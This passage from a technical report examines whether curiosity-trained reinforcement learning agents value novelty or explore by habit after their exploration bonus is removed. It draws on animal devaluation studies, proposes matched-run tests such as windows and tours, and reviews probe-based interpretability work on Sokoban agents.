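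Even a good record of where it has been wouldn't show that the drone values novelty, since it might use the record only to find its way. Or it might use the record in a narrow reflex, such as "if there is an opening in view that I haven't used, go through it". That reflex responds to newness, and in the situations it covers, it meets half of Dickinson's criterion, because the drone's choice changes once it has reason to think the opening leads nowhere new. But the reflex would fail whenever the only unexplored branch was out of sight. Such reflexes could account for most of the exploration, with a more flexible process guiding the drone only when it has to go a long way back to reach an unexplored branch.

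The drone explores the test buildings without a bonus, but that alone fits habit and valuing novelty equally well. To distinguish them, experimenters would need to use buildings where a door doesn't predict new space, and to change what the drone has already seen without changing what is in front of it. Goli and colleagues have published the weights of the explorer and of both fine-tuned versions, so other researchers can run such experiments without repeating the training, which took five and a half days on eight high-end processors.

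## What exploration after the bonus is removed would show

The drone in *Remember to be Curious* kept exploring after training, when nothing rewarded it for doing so. Whether this shows that it wanted to see new places depends on how the developers removed the bonus. They can freeze the policy's weights and run it without the bonus, or they can keep training it on task reward alone. People describe both as exploration that "persists without the bonus", but only continued training could train the exploration away.

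### With the weights frozen

A policy's action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ depend on its weights $\theta$ and on $h$, the observations and actions so far. If the bonus was never part of $h$, switching it off changes neither $\theta$ nor $h$, so the probabilities stay the same and the agent will explore an unfamiliar building as it would have with the bonus on. This holds whether it values novelty, pursues doors or follows a habit. Even an agent that valued the bonus signal would keep exploring, because it cannot detect that the signal is gone.

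Freezing the weights shows whether the policy can explore without further updates. The drone's frozen policy keeps finding its way into new rooms, so it must have learned something that produces exploration. In contrast, the frozen copies of the policy for Groth and colleagues' robot arm only repeated one stage of the arm's behaviour.

The guarantee fails for agents that take the bonus, or the record behind it, as an input. If developers switch off the bonus of a *Never Give Up* agent, its network receives a constant zero instead of a varying number. In training, a low number meant that the agent had just seen something familiar. If the agent then behaves differently, it may have been following the signal, it may have been using the signal as information about novelty, or it may be reacting badly to an input it never met in training.

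### When training continues on task reward

Continued training changes the weights, so exploration can fade. At the junction in the first worked example, the agent had a 60% chance of going right, and the critic valued the junction at 0.48 and the room on the right at 0.20. If the developers now switch off the bonus and the agent goes right, the advantage is

$$A = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.48 = -0.30$$

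and the probability of going right falls from 0.60 to about 0.54. The critic still predicts bonuses that no longer arrive, so the updates count against whatever the agent happens to do. This phase ends when the critic's estimates have come down. If exploring then brings no task reward and costs nothing, the advantages average zero, and the updates no longer push the policy in any consistent direction. Exploration could then survive for a long time simply because nothing removes it.

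Usually exploring does cost something, such as time that the agent could have spent earning task reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent explores when it could do something else, $c$ the average cost of exploring, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. With one score for each of the two actions, as at the junction, an average update changes the gap between the scores by

$$-2\,\alpha\, c\, p\,(1-p)$$

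With a learning rate of 1, and if exploring reduces reward by 0.1, an agent that starts out exploring 90% of the time needs about 66 updates to get down to 50%. One that starts at 99% needs about 540, because it rarely tries the alternative and so has few chances to learn that exploring earns less. Doubling the learning rate or the lost reward halves both numbers. The formula doesn't include the agent's reason for exploring, so two agents with the same motive can give up exploring at very different speeds.

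Exploring may also still bring task reward, as it did when the drone had to find apples. Continued training then gives the agent a reason to explore, whatever its earlier motive was, so all five explanations predict that it will keep exploring. The table therefore covers only cases where exploring brings no task reward and has some drawback.

| Explanation | Weights frozen, bonus off | Training continues, exploring only costs |
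|---|---|---|
| It values the bonus signal | Explores as before, unless it can tell that the signal is gone | Stops early if it can tell; otherwise fades with the updates |
| It values novelty | Explores as before while it expects something new | Keeps exploring at a cost until updates weaken the motive or other goals outweigh it |
| It values correlates of novelty | Heads for doors or keys as before | Keeps pursuing them at a cost until updates weaken that motive |
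| It explores as a means to another goal | Explores as before while it expects to benefit | Stops early if it can tell that exploring doesn't help; otherwise fades |
| It runs exploratory habits | Responds to the same cues as before | Fades as updates weaken each response, perhaps at different speeds for different cues |

The way exploration fades after the bonus is removed might help distinguish a general motive from separate habits. If one motive drives exploration everywhere, weakening it in one building should reduce exploration in others too, whereas separate habits could fade one cue at a time. But habits that rely on the same visual features would also weaken together, so the pattern is weak evidence at best.

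### How much persistence should change our minds

The frozen test tells us little about why an agent explores. Suppose, for illustration, that three explanations are equally likely beforehand: the agent values novelty, it has exploratory habits, or it explores as a means to another goal. With frozen weights, continued exploration has probability 1 under each explanation, so by Bayes' rule, observing it leaves all three at one third.

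Suppose training continues for a fixed number of updates in a task where exploring is useless. Suppose also that the probability of exploration surviving is 0.6 if the agent values novelty, 0.5 if it has only learned habits of exploring, and 0.1 if it was exploring to reach another goal. These numbers are invented, but the last is low because an agent that explores to reach another goal should stop when exploring doesn't help.

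| Explanation | Before | If exploration survives | If exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values novelty | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Exploratory habits | 33% | 42% | 28% |
| Means to another goal | 33% | 8% | 50% |

If an agent keeps exploring after it is retrained without the bonus, that counts heavily against instrumental exploration but barely helps us tell whether the agent values novelty or has only a habit of exploring. To strongly favour the first explanation, we would need a reason to think that a motive survives retraining much better than a habit does, and nobody has measured that in curiosity-trained agents.

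In animal research, persistence is evidence of habit: an animal that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is said to press out of habit. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps exploring after the bonus is removed only if it was exploring for the bonus, because only then does the removal make new rooms worthless to it. If the agent values novelty itself, new rooms are worth as much to it as before, so under Dickinson's account of goal-directed action it should keep exploring. A habit of exploring would also persist, because it never depended on the value of the outcome. Since persistence can't distinguish the two, the revaluation tests in the next section change what the agent can expect to find.

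### Why exploration might stop quickly

An agent that valued novelty could also stop exploring soon after the bonus ends. It may value the task reward more and pass up a side room to pursue it. Further training without the bonus may also have removed the motive, so that the agent valued novelty when the bonus ended but no longer does. Or it may have lost the skills that exploring requires.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that a trained policy can quickly lose skills when reinforcement learning continues on a new task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm that could pick up and place objects had to learn to open a drawer first. It forgot how to handle the objects before it had learned to open the drawer, because it never got far enough to practise. The same thing happened in the dungeon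 game NetHack. The original policy scored over 5,000 points, but after ordinary fine-tuning it scored 647, less than the 776 of a network trained from scratch. Adding a penalty for departing from the original policy's choices raised the score to 10,588.

If an agent stops exploring after a period of training, that doesn't show it never valued novelty, just as the first experiment doesn't show that the arm was never able to place objects. The agent may still have had the motive but no longer been able to find its way back to a junction.

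Wołczyk and colleagues also tested exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game, starting from the first room. It left the first room quickly, although it had never seen that room in its earlier training, so some general ability to explore had survived. Later in fine-tuning, it spent a lot of time in Room 9 and visited a narrower range of rooms than an agent whose training also kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Both agents received a random network distillation bonus throughout. Exploration can therefore shrink even while an agent still receives the bonus, so a decline after the bonus is removed is not necessarily caused by its removal.

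The methods that protected the agent's skills during continued training in these experiments would confound the test. They penalise the policy for choosing actions that differ from its old ones, and its old actions include exploring. An agent trained this way would keep exploring because of the penalty, so its exploration would not show whether it values novelty.

Training settings can also affect how long exploration lasts. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* by Groth and colleagues notes that fine-tuning may completely overwrite behaviour learned from curiosity, or the new policy may keep a fraction of it and stay biased towards exploring as a side effect. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compares fine-tuning an exploration policy with leaving it unchanged as a guide for a new one, and finds the guide more reliable. Lower learning rates and frozen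 early layers improved fine-tuning somewhat, but slowed learning or reduced final performance. An experimenter who used those settings would probably also see exploration last longer, and could mistake the effect of the settings for evidence about the agent's motives.

### C-BET, an explorer inside another policy

A method called Change-Based Exploration Transfer, or C-BET, combines a frozen explorer with continued learning. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, first trained an agent on curiosity alone and then used the result to help new policies learn tasks. Their bonus is

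$$r^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

where $N(s')$ counts how often the agent has seen the new state and $N(c)$ counts how often it has seen the change $c$ that its action produced. The code measures the change by subtracting the panoramic view before the action from the one after it. Suppose the agent has met a view 9 times. If it got there by a change it had seen only once, such as a door opening, the bonus is 1/10. If it got there by an ordinary step that it had seen 991 times, the bonus is 1/1,000.

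Parisi and colleagues designed C-BET to keep an agent interested in certain objects. Their example is a doorbell, which people still like to press after pressing hundreds of others. With an ordinary count bonus, an agent would lose interest in keys after encountering enough of them. C-BET instead counts changes, which rewards the agent for picking up keys and opening doors because these actions succeed much less often than walking does. In this report's terms, C-BET is meant to produce an attachment to correlates of novelty.

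Without resets, both counts would grow until the bonus vanished, so the code resets each to zero at random, with probability 0.001 per step. Resetting them at the start of every episode instead could keep an agent from learning to visit some places. For example, an agent might be able to go from its starting point either to a dead end or to a pair of rooms it can walk back and forth between. With fresh counts each episode, the pair of rooms always offers more bonus, so the agent never learns to visit the dead end. With random resets, the counts often carry over from earlier episodes, so the dead end becomes worth visiting when the agent has neglected it.

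The policy has a recurrent memory but never sees the counts or the resets. If that memory starts empty in each episode, the policy can't tell whether a room currently counts as new, just as with a lifelong bonus. It can still learn which kinds of event usually bring a large bonus, so an interest in keys is easier to learn than an interest in novelty as the bonus measures it.

The main experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls. After training policies on curiosity alone, Parisi and colleagues put them into ten environments without further training and recorded how often they happened to reach the task's goal. Averaged over three training set-ups, C-BET succeeded in 33.64% of episodes, compared with 28.35% for a bonus that counted only states and 18.15% for one that counted only changes. When C-BET had trained in three environments together, it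 reached goals in all ten test environments, seven of which were new to it. These included mazes where it had to open a box to find the key, which it had never encountered in training.

In a second experiment, the agent trained in one realistic 3D apartment and then explored seven other scenes with its weights frozen. It visited more than twice as many distinct positions as any rival curiosity method, and several of those methods did worse than random movement in many scenes. Because the policies were frozen, this result shows how well the agent explored but not what motivated it.

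The agent's attraction to keys also has several possible explanations. The agent may value keys, have a habit of picking up any key in front of it, or seek the new situations that follow. The researchers counted only interactions that led to a change not seen before, so repeatedly picking up and dropping one key in the same place would count as only two interactions. This measure suits a study of useful exploration, but it leaves out the repeated handling of a familiar key that would suggest an attachment to keys or a habit.

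### How the explorer gets overruled

For a new task, Parisi and colleagues add the explorer's action scores $f_i$ to those of a fresh network, $f_e$, and convert the sum into probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{task}} = \text{softmax}(f_e + f_i)$$

Only $f_e$ learns, and it learns only from task reward. Suppose that an agent near a key can either pick it up or walk on, and the explorer scores picking it up 2 points higher. While $f_e$ scores both options equally, the agent picks up the key 88% of the time. If the key turns out to be useless, $f_e$ may learn to score picking it up 3 points lower than walking on. The sum of the two scores is then 1 point higher for walking on, and the agent picks up the key only 27% of the time.

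Someone watching would see the interest in keys die out, although $f_i$ hasn't changed. Deleting $f_e$ returns the rate to 88% at once. An ordinary network isn't divided this cleanly, but later training could still oppose an exploratory tendency without erasing it, and behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the tendency had been opposed or erased.

In the largest set of rooms, the C-BET explorer reached the goal in some episodes on its own, but no agent learned the task once the researchers added the new network, $f_e$. They blame the network's random starting values, which interfered with the explorer's choices before it had learned anything about the task. When exploration conflicts with the task, they suggest multiplying $f_i$ by a factor that shrinks over time, so the agent would stop exploring on a schedule chosen by its designers.

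The runs without resets came closer to removing a bonus, though by accident. In a set of rooms with little variety, the counts grew until the bonus had almost vanished, and training continued with no task reward. The resulting policies were nearly random. On a scale where 1 means all actions are equally likely, their entropy was 0.99 for C-BET and 0.98 for state counts, compared with 0.75 and 0.86 with resets. C-BET's success rate in the ten test environments was 1.68% without resets and 11.37% with them.

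The agent may have stopped exploring because exploration was no longer rewarded, but a random policy can have other causes. The training objective, as in many reinforcement learning systems, includes a small term that favours even action probabilities. When the bonus shrinks towards zero, that term can dominate and spread the probabilities out again. The bonus may also have vanished before the policy learned to explore, which is how Parisi and colleagues explain the poor results. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how well the policy explored while the bonus was still high.

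### Preferences that outlast their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what persists when one reward replaces another. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a blue diamond, in small randomly generated mazes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 agents, 12 stopped there and 96 trained for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal.

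Brown and Young then gave the agents a choice between two objects. With 24 objects, some in colours or shapes absent from training, there were 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. To check whether its choices were coherent, the researchers gave every object a score $V$ and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

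Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is the average over a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Training did not require agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, so the result is a discovery about how such policies generalise.

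Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across all the two-stage agents without distracting objects, features that appeared only in the first goal scored far higher than in agents whose first goal lacked them.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal is worth a fixed amount. In a simplified version, that amount is 1, all values start at 0, and features learn independently and equally fast. Training on the blue diamond gives blue and diamond 0.5 each. Training on the red cross then gives red and cross 0.5 each, and leaves blue and diamond unchanged because the second goal contains neither.

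The outcome is different if the goals share a feature. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 0.5 each, so a red cross is already worth 0.5. Training on the red cross adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between its two features, so red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. Brown and Young found the same pattern in real agents, where a repeated feature became stronger and held back learning of the new one. Their full model, in which agents learn about features at different speeds and features affect one another, predicted the agents' preferences better than a version based only on the last stage of training.

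If this carries over to curiosity, an agent might stay interested in doors after the bonus for novelty ends, and training it to find exits behind doors could strengthen that interest while teaching it less about exits. But it may not carry over. These agents learned to reach objects from ordinary reward, and they had no memory, so they couldn't have valued novelty within an episode. A fixed score per object also can't describe a preference for novelty, because an object becomes less novel with each visit.

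The conditions also made it easy for the preference to persist. In the pipelines behind the persistence result, the first goal was absent from the second-stage mazes, so the agent never lost reward by walking to a blue diamond. An exploring agent that continues training on task reward constantly encounters new rooms and loses some reward with each detour. Brown and Young therefore show that a preference can persist when later training doesn't penalize it, which is weaker evidence than persistence despite a penalty would be. The agents' coherent choices also don't settle whether they act for a goal in Dickinson's sense, because a network with a fixed tendency to approach each shape would choose consistently too.

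### Exploration that task reward can explain

An agent that keeps exploring after its bonus is removed may have learned that exploring helps with the task. This is a serious alternative to the explanation that it values novelty, because agents can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes three conditions for such learning: the environment must repeat, so that what the agent learns stays useful; the agent must have enough memory to use what it has learned; and training must credit exploration for the later rewards it makes possible. These conditions overlap with those gwern listed for curiosity to emerge.

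Rentschler and Roberts tested the conditions with a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned by Q-learning, using only task reward. In one task, the model repeatedly chose among three levers with unknown chances of giving a reward. In the other, it looked for a goal in a small grid with holes and earned more reward for reaching it faster. Each environment stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main experiment, before a new one replaced it. The researchers then shortened this period, or reduced how many tokens of past experience the model could read. Scores were scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an agent that knows the answer in advance gets 1.

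| Mean episodes per environment | Memory in tokens | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

With repetition and enough memory, the agent outperformed Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614 on the levers. In the grid, the agent tended to visit many squares in the first few episodes and later concentrate on routes to the goal. In some runs, though, it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as we would expect of an agent that explores only to find something.

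The scores measure reward, so they are indirect evidence about exploration. With one episode per environment, no agent could beat chance on the levers, because it chooses once and can't use what it learns. A score near 0 shows that exploring no longer increased reward, but an agent that still chose levers out of interest would get the same score. The loss of reward with shorter memory is more informative, because the environments still repeated and an agent with a longer memory could have benefited from exploring.

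The third condition mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. When they trained the agent without credit for rewards in later episodes, its performance hardly changed on the lever task, but in the grid it fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which was still well above chance. They suggest that the network behaves as if it were using Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible payoff for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. A lever the agent knows little about sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent tries it, and its choices settle down as evidence accumulates. They observed this settling in the lever task but have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

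Exploration of this kind fades as the options become familiar, much as it would in an agent that values novelty, but this agent is seeking neither new levers nor information for later use. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another agent that explores without a bonus. It learns to reach a given goal from its own experience, with no external reward. The representations it learns effectively reward exploring until it has reached the goal and favour known routes afterwards. Someone who saw only the behaviour could easily describe it as curiosity that was satisfied by reaching the goal.

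A test of persistence can rule out instrumental exploration only if the agent has had a chance to learn that exploring is useless. Suppose an agent is trained on environments that last 30 episodes, then tested with frozen weights on environments that last only one. It will probably still give up reward in that episode to explore, because in training there were usually many more episodes to come. This exploration is instrumental, but it can look like a taste for novelty because the future benefit the agent learned to expect no longer exists.

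### Studies that come close

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train an agent with a curiosity bonus, remove or fade out the bonus, and then measure how much the agent explores for its own sake. Several come close. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) shrinks an added reward at every step, but that reward guides the agent towards expert behaviour, and the paper compares how fast and slow decay affect task performance. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language-model agents with and without a bonus and finds that learning levels off at a lower level without one. The agents without a bonus never had one, so the comparison shows what a bonus contributes to learning but not which effects remain after it is removed.

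Halfway through a run, *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) switches off the random noise that was producing the exploration, and exploration falls to 1% of its earlier rate. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how a policy that has learned to explore would behave.

Removing a bonus can also be uninformative when the bonus did not change which policies were best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence. Each correct answer earns task reward and can only add to the bonus, so under the paper's conditions the best policies are the same with or without the bonus. An agent that had learned one of these policies would have no reason to change when the bonus stopped.

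Researchers have had a practical reason to measure task performance instead. Caron and colleagues note that developers can reduce a bonus's weight over time, and that a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. From that point of view, exploration that continues after the bonus is removed is mostly an inefficiency, and researchers can see its effect in a lower score without asking what drives it.

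## Tests that separate valuing novelty from habit

To test whether an agent explores for the sake of novelty, an experimenter has to change what the agent can expect to find and leave everything else alone. The model for such a test is a rat experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981), *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, with no food coming out, the group averse to the earned food pressed less. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had learned to dislike a food, and a later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must therefore have known which food the lever earned.

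### The dispute over overtraining

In later experiments by Dickinson's group, much longer training turned lever-pressing into a habit, but this effect has proved hard to reproduce reliably. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was on. After 66 sessions, in which about 1,054 presses earned food, the rats still pressed less once they had an aversion to the food. In the usual procedure, where no tone signals when pressing can earn food, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit.

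Much of the difference came from how predictable the food was. The rats formed a habit when they could earn food during every tone, but their lever pressing stayed goal-directed when they could earn it during only half of the tones. When the cue was instead the insertion of the lever into the cage, they formed a habit either way. Bouton also reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again.

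Other results are just as uneven. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some individuals became less sensitive and others more so. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017) found that rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the start or late in training.

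*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students kept protecting it. Students with 99 practice trials showed no stronger habit than students with 6.

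Some people may appear to act from habit because the devaluation failed. In earlier studies, people ate a snack until they were full, and many then kept pressing a key to earn more of it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snack with an outcome that cost money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one day did, and most students were goal-directed. Habit-like pressing was more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions.

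Bouton's finding suggests that the predictability of reward is a better guide to whether an agent explores by habit than the length of its training. In ordinary houses, a door the agent hasn't used nearly always leads somewhere new, much as every tone brought food. Bouton explains the effect by attention, which may have no counterpart in a policy-gradient update. But there is a simpler reason to expect a similar effect, which is that an agent gains nothing by learning to check what is behind unused doors if they always lead somewhere new.

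### Why novelty is hard to devalue

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines a devaluation experiment for trained AI agents. The experimenter trains identical copies of an agent, some for a short time and others for a long time. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer counts. Finally, the experimenter tests the agent without feedback, and separately checks whether it knows which action earns which outcome.

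Neither method suits a test of whether a maze agent values novelty. The agent doesn't understand instructions, and further training with a bonus of zero would change its habits along with anything else it had learned. Giving it a lot of novelty before the test probably wouldn't work either, because a frozen network has no hunger-like state that novelty could reduce.

An experimenter can, however, use up the novelty of a particular place. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) treats boredom as a result of devaluation, and argues that curiosity depends on devaluation in agents whose goal is to gain knowledge. On this view, a room the agent has already seen is like a food an animal has eaten its fill of. But rooms also lose their novelty in ordinary exploration, and the agent has learned routines suited to that. An agent following the clockwise rule,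 for example, avoids familiar corridors without keeping any record of them. The test therefore has to make a place familiar in a way that never happened in training.

This changes the probability that an action leads to something new, but not the value of new things. A good set of tests should also change where actions lead. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation studies changed only the reward, which two kinds of learner can adapt to. One plans with a model of the environment. The other uses a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states tend to follow the current one, and combines it with the current values of those states. This second learner adapts at once when a room loses its value, but if a corridor starts leading somewhere else, it keeps predicting the old destination until it has relearned the route.

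Unlike with a rat, an experimenter can save a trained agent's weights and memory at a junction and run it twice from the same moment, with a single difference between the runs. In all the tests below, the weights stay frozen, and only the first choice counts because entering a corridor reveals what is there.

### Showing the agent what is there

In the window test, the agent comes to a junction with two corridors. A window lets it see to the end of one corridor and then closes, so the junction looks the same as before. In a second run from the same saved moment, the window shows the other corridor. The score for each corridor is how much less likely the agent is to enter it after seeing inside.

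An agent that values novelty should prefer the unseen corridor, and so should one that values the bonus signal, if it expects the signal to be high in unseen places. An agent looking for an exit will also prefer the unseen corridor if the window shows a dead end, but if the window shows the exit, it will go there. An agent that pursues doors will follow any it can see, so both corridors should have a door at the entrance to make it indifferent between them. An agent acting from habit will ignore the window and make the same choice in both runs.

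The bonus determines what counts as familiar. The drone in *Remember to be Curious* earned its bonus for new views, so a corridor it has seen through a window has lost much of its novelty. If the bonus instead counts visits to positions, the corridor is entirely new until the agent enters it. To make the corridor familiar to an agent trained that way, the experimenter can use a tour, in which the environment moves the agent down the corridor and back whatever actions it chooses.

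The world of three identical corridors shows why both versions are useful. The corridors are numbered clockwise, and the table gives the agent's next choice after it chooses to enter corridor 1.

| Before the second choice | Follows the clockwise rule | Seeks unseen corridors | Seeks corridors it hasn't entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window shows corridor 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Window shows corridor 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
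| Frosted window on corridor 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Tour of corridor 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tour of corridor 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The window on corridor 2 reveals whether an agent follows the clockwise rule, because such an agent still enters corridor 2 even though it has nothing left to see there. An agent that seeks unseen corridors always enters corridor 2 when the window shows corridor 3 and never when it shows corridor 2, so it scores 1. An agent that always follows the clockwise rule scores 0. One that follows the rule 70% of the time and seeks unseen corridors the other 30% scores $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

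The frosted window is a control, like the free food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment. If the agent avoids corridor 2 even when the glass shows nothing, it is avoiding windows rather than familiar places. The tour of corridor 3 identifies an agent that seeks corridors it hasn't entered, which the window test would miss. A tour of corridor 2 can't distinguish valuing novelty from habit, because an agent following the clockwise rule would also choose correctly.

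### A new action as the only way forward

An exploratory habit consists of actions that led to new places in training, so it can't include an action that never did. Pausing never led the drone anywhere new. Suppose the experimenter adds red tiles to the building, and pausing on one opens a panel in the wall. The experimenter holds the drone still on two of these tiles in a practice room, so that it can see what they do, and then puts it in a room whose only exit is one of these panels. In one run the panel leads to unseen space, and in a matched run it leads to a room the drone has just toured.

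If the drone values novelty, it should pause on the tile more often when the space behind the panel is unseen. So should a drone that values the bonus signal and expects to receive it there. A drone that treats panels as doors would open them equally often whether or not it had seen the space behind them, and one looking for an exit would open a panel only while the exit might be behind it. A drone with only exploratory habits has no reason to use the tile at all, let alone to use it more for unseen space.

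Passing this test would be strong evidence against habit, but failing it would be only weak evidence for habit, because most policies never had to learn within a single episode what a new action does. The experimenter could teach the skill beforehand by rewarding the drone for opening panels, with new and familiar rooms behind them equally often. This might make opening panels a habit, but the habit wouldn't favour new rooms.

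### A familiar key against something new

Parisi and colleagues designed C-BET to keep agents interested in objects such as keys. To test whether such an agent wants the key or the novelty that used to go with it, an experimenter could let it handle a key, then place that key and another object at equal distances from the agent. The other object should be new to the agent in that episode but common in training, such as a ball, because the network might not process a completely unfamiliar object correctly.

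An agent should go to the ball if it values novelty within the episode or expects the bonus signal there. An agent that values keys should go to the key. An agent that explores to reach some other goal has no reason to go to either, as long as nothing in the maze is locked. An agent with a habit of picking up keys also goes to the key, but if a barrier blocks the straight path, only an agent that values keys should look for a way around it.

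The distances need to vary, because a network can pursue different things in different places. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy trained to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted it more, even when the walking distance was the same. A test at a single distance could easily have suggested that the policy pursued only the cheese, or only the corner.

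### The signal without the novelty

The last of these tests works only for an agent that can detect its bonus, such as the *Never Give Up* agent. The experimenter gives the agent a high bonus in a corner it has already explored and zero in new rooms, long enough for it to notice the pattern. At a junction, the agent then has to choose between the corner and an unvisited room.

An agent that values the signal should return to the corner, and one that values novelty should enter the new room. An agent that pursues doors goes wherever there is a door, and one looking for an exit tries the new room if the exit could be there. An agent acting from habit continues as before. Some habits might depend on the signal, such as staying put while the number is high, but the number at the junction is the same whichever way the agent goes.

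A preference for the corner would still be ambiguous, because an agent that values novelty may have learned to use the number as a gauge of how much is new nearby and be misled when the gauge is wrong. The experimenter can reduce this risk by making the corner small and easy to recognise, so that the agent can tell from memory that the gauge is wrong. With language models, the experimenter can also directly change what the model believes about the signal. For a policy that never receives the bonus, all five explanations predict no effect.

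### How an agent can fail for the wrong reason

An agent that values novelty may still be unable to reach the unseen corridor. The experimenter should therefore check that it can enter each corridor in other circumstances, and switch which side the unseen corridor is on between runs. Windows, panels and tiles can also disrupt a network that has never encountered them, so the training mazes should include them without teaching the agent the choice being tested. For example, the training windows could look into sealed rooms, so that the agent never has to decide during training whether to enter a place it has seen through glass.

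Weak memory is the most serious problem, because an agent that forgets what the window showed behaves just like one that doesn't care. A short delay between the window and the choice helps, but the experimenter should also check in each episode whether the agent still has the information. An average could miss the episodes where it doesn't. In the earlier work that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues criticise, people's liking for the snack had fallen on average, but some individuals still wanted it. Since a network can't answer a questionnaire as people can, the experimenter has to read its internal state.

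### Plans and goals inside networks

Researchers have already used the methods for these tests on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The agents are recurrent networks that learned from task reward alone, without a curiosity bonus or a built-in model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on such an agent. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a network's activations $g$ and gives each possible answer $k$ a score $w_k \cdot g$. Here, each probe took the activations for one square of the board. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both sets included "never" as a possible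 answer. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the activations contained information about the agent's future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan by adding a probe's vector to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In levels with a short and a long route, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Edits meant to make it push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

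A probe, which is a simple model that reads information from a network's state, may find information that the network doesn't use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) say that a network causally represents a plan only if a probe can read the plan from its state and changing that state changes the plan accordingly. Their probe for the direction of box pushes met both conditions. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for rare answers, was 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2%, but edits based on it worked in only 5.5% of cases. The researchers also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none.

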